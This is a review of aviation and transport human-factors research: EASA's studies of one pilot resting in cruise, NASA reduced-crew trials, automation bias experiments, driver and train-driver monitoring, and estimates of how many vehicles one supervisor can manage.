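EASA commissioned the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and its German counterpart, DLR, to find out whether eMCO, in which one pilot rests during cruise, could be as safe as operations with today's crews. In the project's two simulator experiments, a pilot faced a problem after a period alone, then had to work with a colleague who had been resting.

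### The manufacturers' proposal

Very long flights carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two stay on duty. Aircraft manufacturers want airlines to operate these flights with fewer pilots. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes rest segments of 120 to 150 minutes during cruise.

European guidance already allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, a practice called controlled rest. That pilot then needs 20 minutes to recover before taking control. An eMCO segment would last about three times as long as the nap, and airlines would plan it into the flight.

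A segment can begin only if the autopilot is engaged and the crew expects no bad weather or other trouble that would cut the rest period short. The pilots brief each other, then one leaves or goes to sleep. The pilot flying ends the segment early if the workload becomes too high or a major decision comes up.

New equipment is supposed to make up for the missing pilot. The manufacturers told the researchers that the aircraft would monitor the pilot for incapacitation, but did not disclose how or how well this would work. They also withheld details of the systems that would support the briefings, so the researchers had to assess the proposal without seeing its most important parts.

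### The A350 experiment

In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 training simulator in Munich. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, recorded video, asked the pilots to rate their workload and awareness, and interviewed them afterwards. The pilot in command always took the resting role, so the colleague left at the controls, usually a senior first officer, had to decide whether to wake them.

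A researcher took each captain to a briefing room or coffee bar, then brought them back two or three minutes after the pilot flying pressed a call button. Because the captains had not slept, the procedure imitated sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, by barring them from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes after the call.

One scenario was a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires with a sick passenger. Ten minutes after the pilot flying was left alone, the cabin crew reported that the passenger was dizzy. Ten minutes later he was unconscious, and ten minutes after that he seemed stable. In a final call, the pilot heard that the passenger's condition was critical and that a doctor wanted to land as soon as possible. Meanwhile the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to divert, worsened until the airport closed.

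Four pilots called the captain back after the first or second report. The other five waited until the last report, when a diversion was unavoidable. Some who waited said their priority was to reach the destination, and some who called early said they had expected their workload to rise. Most coped comfortably, and the median rating for mental demand while alone was 3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

One pilot flying chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. According to Niedermeier and Buch, he found the error himself, but only after the captain had returned and he was explaining his decision. They went to Faro instead. Having to explain a plan to a second pilot can therefore help the first catch an error.

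The correction would have added only a few minutes to the flight, but a crew that discovered the closure on approach would have had less time to find another airport. The captain's return was not a complete safeguard. In another crew, the returning captain himself first chose Lisbon because he had missed a notice about the airport.

In the other scenario, a flight from Munich to San Francisco, a hydraulic system overheated as the aircraft approached the North Atlantic. The warning was one of the written reasons for ending the segment, and all nine pilots called the captain. As the captain sat down, a second hydraulic system began to lose fluid. The pilot flying had to work through the resulting checklists alone, while the aircraft's displays showed an advisory to land as soon as possible.

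This was much harder. The median rating for mental demand was 7.9 before the captain was back on duty and 6.8 afterwards. Two pilots gave the maximum of 10 for the first period, and two gave zero. All nine pilots switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and later blamed his workload. A warning alerted him, and he re-engaged it at once.

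Three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, although the failure had not affected the reversers. The result ruled out the nearby airports, leaving London, about an hour farther away, as the alternative. Niedermeier and Buch could not tell whether the crews had forgotten the reversers or wanted an extra safety margin. The captains had returned before the crews made their final choice of airport, so if this was an error, both pilots missed it.

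Captains started helping before the 15-minute wait ended in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic runs, mostly by calculating landing distances or joining the decision. Several pilots called the fixed wait artificial. It is understandable that a captain who is responsible for the flight and feels awake would help early, but people judge their own sleep inertia poorly. Because of this early help, the workload ratings understate what a pilot would face if the colleague stayed out of the work for the full 15 minutes.

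The pilot flying had to choose between deciding without the captain and losing time by waiting. In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying began a diversion before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those the crew later changed the decision. Another pilot kept flying towards Iceland while he waited, which took him farther from the airports in Britain.

The experiment had no comparison group of crews who faced the same events with both pilots on duty throughout, and such crews might also have overlooked the closure of Lisbon. The ratings from before and after the captain's return are not a substitute, because the problems changed as the flight went on. The simulator also could not reproduce the pressure not to wake a superior for what might be a false alarm, which almost all the pilots mentioned as a hazard.

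### The A320 experiment on sleep and fatigue

In the other experiment, at DLR's simulator in Braunschweig, the resting pilots actually slept. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested five crews in an Airbus A320 cockpit. This time the captain flew while the first officer rested, wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity, eye movements and facial muscles.

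*Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan* (Buch, 2023) originally called for ten crews to fly the test twice, once after a rest and once without one, so that each crew could be compared with itself. After ten months of recruiting, only five crews had agreed to take part. DLR paid for their travel but not their time, and the proposal was politically sensitive among pilots. Each crew therefore flew only once, so the rested and unrested groups were small and made up of different people.

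The crews arrived at three in the morning, after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep, and began flying at six. Two crews completed a 150-minute segment, including 20 minutes for the first officer to recover from sleep. For the other three, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, and the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The two crews that completed the segment faced the same events, but only after the first officer had been back on duty for more than half an hour.

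The first officers slept reasonably well in the cockpit seat. Those in the full segments slept for 99 minutes on average. Those in the shortened segments slept for 38 minutes and had been awake for about four minutes when the fire began. The figures for the shortened segments cover only two of the three first officers because one recording failed.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone. They rated themselves at least 7 out of 9 for sleepiness and 5 out of 7 for fatigue. Several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The two who flew the full segment also became very bored. Zon and Roelen describe the result as high fatigue in 80% of crews, which can suggest a much larger sample than five.

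Flying alone, the early start, the short night and the time spent flying may each have caused some of this fatigue. No crew flew the same route with both pilots on duty throughout for comparison. The captains also had to do without coffee and food, which they would normally use to stay alert. Some moved less, or called the cabin crew and controllers less often, to avoid waking their colleague. One captain suggested that an exhausted pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem in an emergency than one who had just woken up.

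The crews responded to the fire at similar speeds. The table gives the average time from the start of the fire to each action.

| Action | Full segment (2 crews) | Shortened segment (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the engine to idle | 0.9 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Press the engine fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 minute | 1.2 minutes |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
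| Clear the fire warning | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The gap in the last row comes mostly from one crew that took 11 minutes to clear the warning, a task that is not urgent. For the urgent actions, Fischer and colleagues found no noticeable difference between crews with a recently woken pilot and those without.

That is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. The researchers could not run a meaningful statistical test because one group had two crews and the other had three. The captain was awake throughout and could keep the response going, so the times reflect the crew's performance more than that of the pilot who had slept. In one of the three shortened segments, the first officer judged himself unfit to act. The captain did both jobs and checked his own work, and the crew still completed the procedure.

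The conditions were also fairly easy. The airport closure had already woken the first officers, those whose sleep was recorded had been in light sleep, and an engine fire has a well-structured checklist. Fischer and colleagues say that sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed, but they did not analyse the crews' choice of diversion airport. Waking from deep sleep at night to an unfamiliar fault would be a harder test. Published research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

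Crews whose segment ended early said they found it difficult to resume working as a pair, partly because one pilot had just woken up and partly because that pilot had missed so much. One captain deliberately slowed down to give his colleague time to wake. The experiment had no special procedure for the briefing after an early return, so a better procedure might help. The A350 crews did have a checklist for that briefing, but the log of the hydraulic scenario gives a time for it in only three of nine runs.

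### NASA's reduced-crew and ground co-pilot trials

An earlier NASA study included the comparison missing from both European experiments. In *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, Bailey and colleagues (2017) had pilots fly normal flights and handle system failures in a simulator with current equipment. Some flew as a normal pair, some as a reduced crew and some alone. Pilots flying alone reported significantly more workload than pairs and rated safety and performance lower. Every crew, including the single pilots, still overcame the failures.

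These results fit the A350 experiment, in which all the pilots handled the hydraulic failures but some were close to their limit. The results are mainly evidence about sharing workload. A pilot who is overloaded while handling one failure has less attention left for the next, and a study in which every pilot succeeds cannot measure how often overload leads to an accident.

NASA also tried moving the second pilot to the ground. In trials by Joel Lachter and colleagues, pairs of airline pilots handled problems while sitting together and while in separate rooms. They preferred to sit together, and when separated they sometimes lost track of who was doing what. Pilots who share a cockpit can see each other reach for a switch, but when they are apart, someone has to announce the action or a display has to show it.

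A ground pilot can share the workload, check entries and question decisions, and these trials are relevant to all three jobs. The ground pilot is also awake, unlike a colleague sleeping in a bunk. But a ground pilot would need a working data link to take over, and two flights sharing one ground pilot might need help at the same time.

### Detecting incapacitation

Neither European experiment tested what would happen if the pilot at the controls became incapacitated. This is the most serious gap, because the only other pilot might be asleep. The project relied on earlier research instead. Zon and Roelen report that Harper and colleagues (1971) simulated subtle incapacitation and measured how long it took anyone to detect it. Detection took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of a minute and a half.

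Zon and Roelen use that average as a benchmark for any replacement. A colleague may notice odd control inputs, sweating or a change in skin colour, and can ask a question. Zon and Roelen found no single instrument that covers all these signs. Eye-tracking cameras can detect drowsiness but may work less well with sunglasses or changing light. Software that checks for illogical inputs has little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time.

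A system could ask the pilot to press a button at intervals, as some trains do. Frequent requests would be a nuisance, but making them less often would delay detection. Cabin crew could also check on the pilot, say every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the average wait for the next visit would be seven and a half minutes, five times Harper's average. The crew might still miss a pilot who was confused but could answer a routine question, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew at all.

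The autopilot would have to keep the aircraft safe while the resting pilot woke, recovered and reached the controls. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically remain capable of useful action for only 15 to 30 seconds. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) cite US figures on pilot incapacitation from 1980 to 1989 in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, the project's study of flights with only one pilot on board. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. The aircraft and operations differed in other ways, so the second pilot may not explain the whole gap. An eMCO flight would fall somewhere between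 these two-pilot and single-pilot flights, because its second pilot needs time to respond.

### Which jobs the experiments tested

The two European experiments covered the second pilot's five jobs very unevenly.

| Job | A350 experiment | A320 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing workload | Tested with a medical problem and hydraulic failures, without a two-pilot comparison | Tested during an engine fire, after the first officer had returned |
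| Catching errors | Observed in individual cases, such as the closed airport | Observed only as cross-checks during the fire |
| Challenging decisions | Partly tested when captains reviewed a diversion | Not analysed |
| Noticing incapacitation | Not tested | Not tested, though captains reported their own drowsiness |
| Taking over | Not tested: captains returned to monitor, without having slept | Not tested: first officers woke to assist a captain who was still flying |

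In both experiments, the pilot left alone could still fly, so the other pilot returned to help. Replacing an unconscious colleague would be harder because nobody could explain the situation.

### Why equivalent safety was not demonstrated

Zon and Roelen combined the experiments with literature reviews, interviews and a large pilot survey. They went through about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to smoke in the cockpit, and asked how each would change with one pilot resting. In June 2025 they concluded that eMCO could not currently be shown to be as safe as normal two-pilot flight. The main obstacles were detecting incapacitation, replacing the cross-check and coping with sleep inertia.

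Losing the cross-check is the broadest of these problems. An aircraft system could verify some predictable actions, but the project found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague who can check all kinds of tasks and decisions. Pilots would have to check the rest of their own work, and a pilot who has misunderstood a notice may misread it the same way again.

The pilot at the controls also could not leave to use the toilet. Healthy pilots go on average a little more than every two hours, so a 150-minute segment would often be too long. If the need became urgent, the pilot might have to wake a colleague, who would then be groggy when left in charge.

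The researchers did not estimate an accident rate, and their samples were far too small to do so, so their conclusion does not prove that eMCO is dangerous. Even if none of nine crews had made a dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 28% per flight of that kind, at 95% confidence. For the same reason, the crews' success with the hydraulic failures can't establish that eMCO is safe. EASA requires equivalent safety, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to change the rule.

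The manufacturers reply that the researchers did not test the cockpits in which eMCO would take place. Buch anticipated a similar objection when he planned to use A320 simulators, which lack some of the automation in newer aircraft. He chose failures that would affect crews in much the same way in either cockpit, and concentrated on how people made decisions. The researchers later moved the failure experiment to the newer A350, but its cockpit was also designed for two pilots on duty.

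The objection is partly valid. In the A350 simulator, pilots had to enter the hydraulic failures by hand before calculating a landing distance. A future system could do that automatically, and could also warn that Lisbon was closed or suggest other airports. Several pilots asked for such a tool. Better automation might also reduce the workload enough for a pilot to wait for a groggy colleague. But it wouldn't make that colleague wake up faster, and a system that recommends an airport could repeat the pilot's mistake if it used the same outdated information. The manufacturers could strengthen their case by letting independent researchers test the systems they kept confidential.

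The two-pilot rule remains in place. Since the project ended, EASA has turned to the "smart cockpit", new flight-deck technology that it wants to assess first as a way to make two-pilot flights safer. Airlines could then record how often an incapacitation monitor or automatic cross-check fails while a second pilot is awake to deal with the failure. They would learn less about how a pilot behaves when that system is the only other check.

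## Experiments on watching automation and on machine co-pilots

When one pilot and a machine replace two pilots, the pilot has to monitor the machine, and designers may also want the machine to monitor the pilot. Many experiments on these arrangements used automation that is now old. Newer systems may fail less often and provide clearer explanations of their actions, but human attention has not improved. Findings about how people monitor should therefore remain valid longer than findings about a particular machine.

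### What pilots think about while automation flies

Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in flight*, asked 18 airline pilots what they were thinking about as they flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator towards New York. An experimenter interrupted each pilot eight times, two minutes apart. Each time, the pilot gave a number to indicate whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated, such as what to have for dinner.

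The pilots could choose between two levels of automation. At the lower level, the autopilot steered along the route, but the pilot worked out when to descend and set each altitude and speed. At the higher level, the flight management computer planned the descent as well.

The higher level freed some attention for planning. Pilots using it were thinking about the flight more generally in 56% of their answers, compared with 29% at the lower level. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common at both levels, at 18% and 21%. They varied more with performance, from 21% when pilots were meeting their altitude and speed targets to 7% when they were missing them.

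A more reliable autopilot could therefore make pilots less attentive simply because more flights would go to plan. But the stray thoughts may have done no harm, since they were most common when nothing was wrong. The comparison between levels is also weak, because the pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower level.

### Missed call-outs

Casner and Schooler found in *Vigilance impossible* (2015) that stray thoughts can accompany monitoring errors. Sixteen 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, acted as pilot monitoring in a simulator and knew that experimenters were observing them. They had to make the standard call-outs as the aircraft descended to each assigned altitude. They missed 35 of 142 call-outs (25%), and only one pilot made every call.

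Other duties were a major reason pilots missed call-outs. Pilots who were talking or operating equipment when a call-out came due made it 42% of the time, compared with 82% for pilots who were only monitoring. Many of those duties, such as answering the radio, belong to the pilot monitoring, so sharing the workload and catching errors compete for the same person's attention. A machine that took over some of the routine work could help if it needed little supervision itself.

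The effect of unrelated thoughts depended on their timing. During the arrival, when call-outs came in quick succession, pilots made 68% of the call-outs due just before they reported an unrelated thought and 91% of those due just before a flight-related one. During the approach, which had longer gaps between altitude changes, they made 92% before an unrelated thought and 70% before a flight-related one. Casner and Schooler think that pilots often saved their daydreaming for the gaps. This is plausible, but the groups are small, and the 92% is 12 call-outs out of 13.

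Monitoring pilots' thoughts wandered about equally often whether their colleague flew by hand or used full automation. Their role made a bigger difference. With full automation, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 41% of the time as pilot monitoring and 21% as pilot flying, even though they watched the same system and had similar amounts of other work in both roles. Responsibility for the flight path probably kept the pilot flying more involved. If so, a designer who makes automation the pilot flying gives the person the less engaging role.

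Laboratory studies usually find that people watching for rare signals get worse at spotting them within about 15 minutes. The pilots' call-outs did not deteriorate, but each flight lasted only 16.5 minutes on average, and other tasks interrupted the monitoring. A pilot left alone in cruise for two hours would have a much duller job.

The other pilot in the simulator was working for the experimenters, who had told participants not to expect any unprompted help. A normal colleague might have reminded them about a late call-out. The 25% miss rate is therefore better evidence about a lone monitor than about a crew.

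The same 16 pilots also flew without automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues found in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact. The pilots were weaker at the thinking that goes with hand-flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, and this weakness was linked to how much their thoughts wandered under automation. After a handover, a pilot might therefore be able to steer the aircraft but not know where to go.

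### Train drivers and car drivers

The evidence on train drivers at GoA2 supports the same conclusion but concerns fatigue and workload more than missed hazards. *The Human Factor in Grades of Automation Level 2* (Bosch and Naumann, 2025) summarises research at DLR that found more monotony, lower workload, and a higher risk of fatigue and of losing track of the situation. It recommends regular manual driving, as well as more communication and simulator practice in handling disruption.

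Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Swedish drivers and adds boredom and loss of skill to the list. That part is a desk study of how the job would change, so it is weaker evidence than measurements of drivers at work. The report also describes a Dutch simulation in which the move to GoA2 increased the workload of traffic and network controllers. Automation can therefore give control-room staff more work while leaving drivers with too little to do.

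Researchers can test whether boredom affects safety by recording how far a train is from a hazard when the driver begins emergency braking, since a bored driver is not necessarily slow to brake. Spring, McIntosh and colleagues measured this distance in *Level of automation*, using 40 students and a simulated passenger train. At 160 km/h, a train travels 44 metres during each second of delay.

Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar monitoring job, usually with far less training. *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit* argues that carmakers are repeating aviation's approach, in which engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to pilots. Drivers often misunderstood what automated features could do, according to a 2019 review by Casner and Edwin Hutchins reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and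 Drivers*. In a 2018 European survey, 11% of drivers thought they could nap, read a newspaper or watch a film while a motorway driving system was on.

Casner and Hutchins also found that owners' manuals list system limits that a driver would struggle to guess. Some collision-warning systems may not detect pedestrians below a certain height. On a bend, adaptive cruise control can start following a car in another lane. A driver who doesn't know about these limits could watch the road closely and still be surprised by what the car does.

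*Mind the road* (2025) attributes the loss of vigilance in partly automated driving to reduced engagement. Its experiment used scalp electrodes to compare 28 people's brain activity during manual and partly automated driving in a simulator. Such measurements can be informative before anything goes wrong, but a change in brain activity is only indirect evidence that a driver would miss a pedestrian.

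### An aid that points out problems

Automation can also do some of the watching and alert the person when something needs attention. In the late 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist working with Kathleen Mosier at NASA, tested how such an aid affects the person's own monitoring. Skitka's report, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick and had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

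Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid was right about 88, failed to announce six, and was wrong about six. The percentages below come from the average scores.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
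|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 41% missed | 3% missed |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 65% followed | Had no advice to follow |

The first row counts only correct responses, while the second counts an event as missed only if the student did not respond at all. The rows are therefore hard to compare with each other, but the groups can be compared fairly within each row. On the silent events, the groups differed by about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

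Psychologists use "omission error" for failing to notice something the aid missed, and "commission error" for following its wrong advice. In this experiment, students failed to respond properly to correct advice about 6% of the time, but followed wrong advice 65% of the time. The aid still raised the average from 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. But a student who did exactly what the aid advised would have scored 88, so the students added almost nothing to the aid's advice, even though their instruments were perfectly reliable.

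The results also suggest that an aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than roughly one event in five. Compared with having no aid, correct advice raised students' accuracy on an event by about 13 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 38 points when the aid stayed silent about an event, and by about 65 when its advice was wrong, since students without the aid had no reason to respond to a false alarm. The estimate assumes that failures are split evenly between silence and wrong advice, and that people would go on trusting the aid as much, which they might not. In a cockpit, one serious failure could also outweigh many small improvements.

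The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they thought it detected 81% of events, when it actually detected 94%. They could doubt the aid in general and still not check a particular message, because checking took attention that the joystick task was already using.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that both experts and novices became complacent when they had other manual tasks to do at the same time. Simple practice did not remove this complacency.

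### Solo participants and pairs

Skitka and her colleagues then tested whether a second person would help. They recruited 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot, using the joystick and pressing all the buttons. The other acted as co-pilot, helping to watch the map and gauges while also working through multiplication problems, which stood in for duties such as navigation and radio calls.

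The aid again stayed silent on six events and gave wrong advice on six others. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events on which the aid was silent and followed its wrong advice an average of 3.25 times. Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone on either measure. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published version of the comparison, reports the same result.

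If the two students had checked independently, the redundancy calculation would predict a clear improvement. Someone who misses 1.85 events out of six misses 31% of them. Two such people working independently would both miss an event about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. An experiment of this size could have failed to detect a small benefit, but it would probably have detected one that large.

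The students also received different instructions. Some were told that they could check the aid's advice, some that they must check it, and some that people tend to rely too much on such aids and make particular errors as a result. Students in the last group followed wrong advice 2.6 times on average, compared with 3.3 for those told they must check and 3.8 for those told only that they could. Adding the word "Verify" to each message had no effect.

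None of the instructions reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that when the machine misses a problem, people have no message to check, as they do when its advice is wrong. Training people to question a machine's advice may therefore do little to help them catch problems the machine fails to mention.

NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots, all flying in two-person crews, and they also showed automation bias. The study had no solo pilots for comparison, so it cannot show how much a second pilot helps.

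### Why two people can miss the same cue

Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when other people share a task. In a 1989 study she cites, people detecting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Partners who each believe the other is watching may both look less carefully.

The aid could also cause both people to miss the same problem, even if they are trying hard, if both wait for it to alert them. A more practical explanation is that the co-pilots were busy with multiplication while the pilots were busy with the joystick. That would fit Casner and Schooler's finding that monitoring pilots missed more call-outs when they had something else to do.

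The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they call for different remedies. If each person leaves the checking to the other, assigning each of them specific instruments would make that harder. If the monitoring aid is their only source of information, assigning instruments would not help, and one of them would need a separate source. If the second person is too busy, someone has to remove or postpone other work.

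The pairs also differed from airline crews. They were students earning course credit, with only a few minutes' practice and no captain, briefings or standard call-outs. The result is good evidence that adding a second person does not by itself prevent automation bias, but much weaker evidence about two pilots who have trained for years to check each other.

### A co-pilot that shares the steering

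Some car designers try to avoid the monitoring problem by keeping the driver involved in steering. *From the Concept of Being “the Boss” to the Idea of Being “a Team”* (2021), by engineers in Spain and Italy, describes an adaptive co-pilot that steers at the same time as the driver instead of taking turns. It works in five steps:

1. Sensors monitor the driver's attention, the car's movement and the road.
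2. A program uses this information to decide how much authority the co-pilot should have, from none up to a fixed maximum.
3. A controller predicts the car's path over the next short period. It works out a turning force for the steering wheel that balances staying on course, comfort and effort, within limits on how far the car may drift in its lane.
4. A motor applies that force, which is stronger when the co-pilot has more authority. The driver can feel it and push against it.
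5. A display shows how much authority the co-pilot has.

The controller calculates a force instead of a wheel angle because drivers also steer by applying force. A motor that held the wheel at a fixed angle would be harder to override. This resembles the horse-and-rider model, but the automation also decides how much control the driver has.

The engineers tested the co-pilot with five drivers in a simulator. They repeatedly distracted the drivers with a second task and compared four conditions: manual driving, two kinds of commercial lane assistance, and the adaptive co-pilot. They concluded that the co-pilot offered the best balance of performance, safety and comfort, because it kept drivers involved but helped more when they looked away. The result is promising for a prototype, but five drivers are too few to show how drivers in general would respond, and the team was evaluating its own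 design.

The scenario also favoured the machine, since a distracted driver is most likely to benefit from its help. A harder test would involve an attentive driver and a co-pilot that makes an error. If the driver steered around debris that the sensors had missed, the co-pilot would pull the car back towards it. The design should keep that pull weak when the driver is attentive, but if the camera system misclassified a glance at a mirror as distraction, the pull would become stronger just as the driver needed to resist it. Researchers would need to measure how often drivers gave in to incorrect steering and how often they resisted correct steering.

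### Machines that watch for inattention

An adaptive co-pilot depends on detecting inattention reliably. In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues (2025) looked for physical signs of mental fatigue in 14 professional drivers in a GoA2 simulator. DLR's wider work on detection measures brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and skin conductance in simulators and real-world tests. Bosch and Naumann see potential in combining several sensors.

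Even a fairly accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms if dangerous inattention is rare. Suppose a driver is dangerously inattentive for 20 minutes out of 1,000. A detector that recognises 90% of those minutes and wrongly flags 5% of the others would give 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false, and the driver might soon learn to ignore them.

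The detector also has to distinguish dangerous inattention from harmless daydreaming. The pilots in Casner and Schooler's 2015 experiment reported unrelated thoughts in 36% of their answers but still made three-quarters of their call-outs. An alarm for every stray thought would interrupt them often. It may be better to check whether the person has done something specific, such as making a call-out. If they haven't, the system could start with a spoken question, since an unnecessary emergency stop could injure passengers.

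### Assistants that question and advise the pilot

Questions might also help prevent inattention. *Thoughts in flight* cites a 2006 experiment by Casner in which brief conversation between pilots about where they were and where they were going next reversed the loss of awareness associated with navigation automation. In TRL's *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, an experimenter questioned ten participants about the task at fixed intervals during an undemanding drive in a train simulator, to give them more to think about.

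An assistant based on a language model could ask such questions without a second person on board. For example, answering "Which airport would you use if we lost an engine now?" would require the pilot to look at the weather and the map. The assistant would need to ask before giving its own answer, to keep the pilot's answer independent. It would also need to stay silent during radio calls and other tasks, because pilots missed many call-outs when they were busy.

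Using an assistant to run checklists carries a different risk, that pilots may become less engaged. *Vigilance impossible* cites 1991 work by Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani, who found that electronic checklists might have this effect when they studied them as a way to improve monitoring. Speech recognition is much better now, but a pilot who hears a machine announce that an item is complete still has to decide whether to look at the switch. An assistant that asked the pilot to read out the switch position would preserve more of the original check, provided it could compare the answer with a separate sensor.

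Researchers studying advice on diversions need to record both how often pilots accept bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones. Suppose an assistant recommends a suitable airport in 95 cases out of 100. A pilot who accepts every recommendation makes five bad choices. A second pilot, who checks the machine more carefully, rejects all five bad recommendations but also replaces ten good ones with worse airports, and so makes ten bad choices. The second pilot could still be safer if the five bad recommendations led to closed runways and the ten worse airports only gave passengers a longer journey by road.

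## Experiments on supervising vehicles from a distance

Moving the second pilot to the ground saves little money unless that person can oversee several flights at once. Researchers have therefore tried to work out how many vehicles one person can supervise before some of them wait too long for help.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one person can operate at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again.

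Suppose a drone has a neglect time of eight minutes and an interaction time of two. It takes up two minutes in every ten, or a fifth of the person's attention, so the person can look after five such drones in turn:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 8 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5

The "+ 1" is the drone that the person is dealing with while the other four fly by themselves.

The same reasoning works for mixed fleets. One vehicle that needs half a person's attention and two that need a fifth each would leave a tenth to spare. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect tolerance this way to identify which combinations of robots one person could manage.

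The estimate assumes that each vehicle needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. A designer can also raise the estimate without making the vehicle more capable. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time goes up even though it gets less done.

### Measured fan-out

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea by having groups of eight people race to search computer mazes, each with 18 simulated robots. They offered cash prizes because some earlier participants had collected their pay without trying very hard. The table gives the average number of robots that were making progress at any moment.

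| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, on a smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

One person using much the same controls could keep from one to nine robots busy, depending on the robot, the maze and the screen. A drone company that measured how many drones one operator could supervise over open farmland might not be able to use the same number in a city.

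Mistakes in supervising these robots also did little harm, because the robots never crashed and one that stopped lost only time. When a person kept five of the 18 moving, the other 13 stood idle, which delivery drones cannot do in flight.

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting robots run without a person, but this overestimated how long people left them alone. People redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave robots they didn't trust short, easy goals. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress before it stops or receives another command, and divided that by interaction time. In the example above, both formulas give five for a drone that keeps flying while the person interacts with it, but the newer formula gives four for a robot that stands still during the interaction.

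*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The drone in the example can run by itself for eight minutes. If the supervisor checks it after three minutes, fan-out falls from five to two and a half. If the supervisor waits 12 minutes, the drone waits four minutes for help. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated the fan-out people achieved. Training supervisors to recognize when they can safely look away could therefore raise their capacity without any change to the drone.

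### Time spent waiting for attention

A vehicle may have to wait before the interaction even starts. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the interaction time. With two minutes of waiting, the example becomes:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 8 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1 = 3

They mean this as an upper limit. A company that used it as a staffing target would leave no margin for a bad day.

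Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for a supervisor's attention by having 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones on a mission against air defences. The drones followed their routes automatically, but the supervisors had to change the plan when targets or threats changed. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the supervisor dealt with another drone, and an average of 264 seconds because the supervisor had not noticed a problem. Some people forgot to act on a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a danger area.

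Including the waits cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four decision aids people used. The smallest cut, 36%, came with the most automated aid, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the supervisor objected within 30 seconds. Another aid highlighted busy periods in the schedule and recommended changes. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, and in the busier sessions their drones queued for longer than those under the most automated aid.

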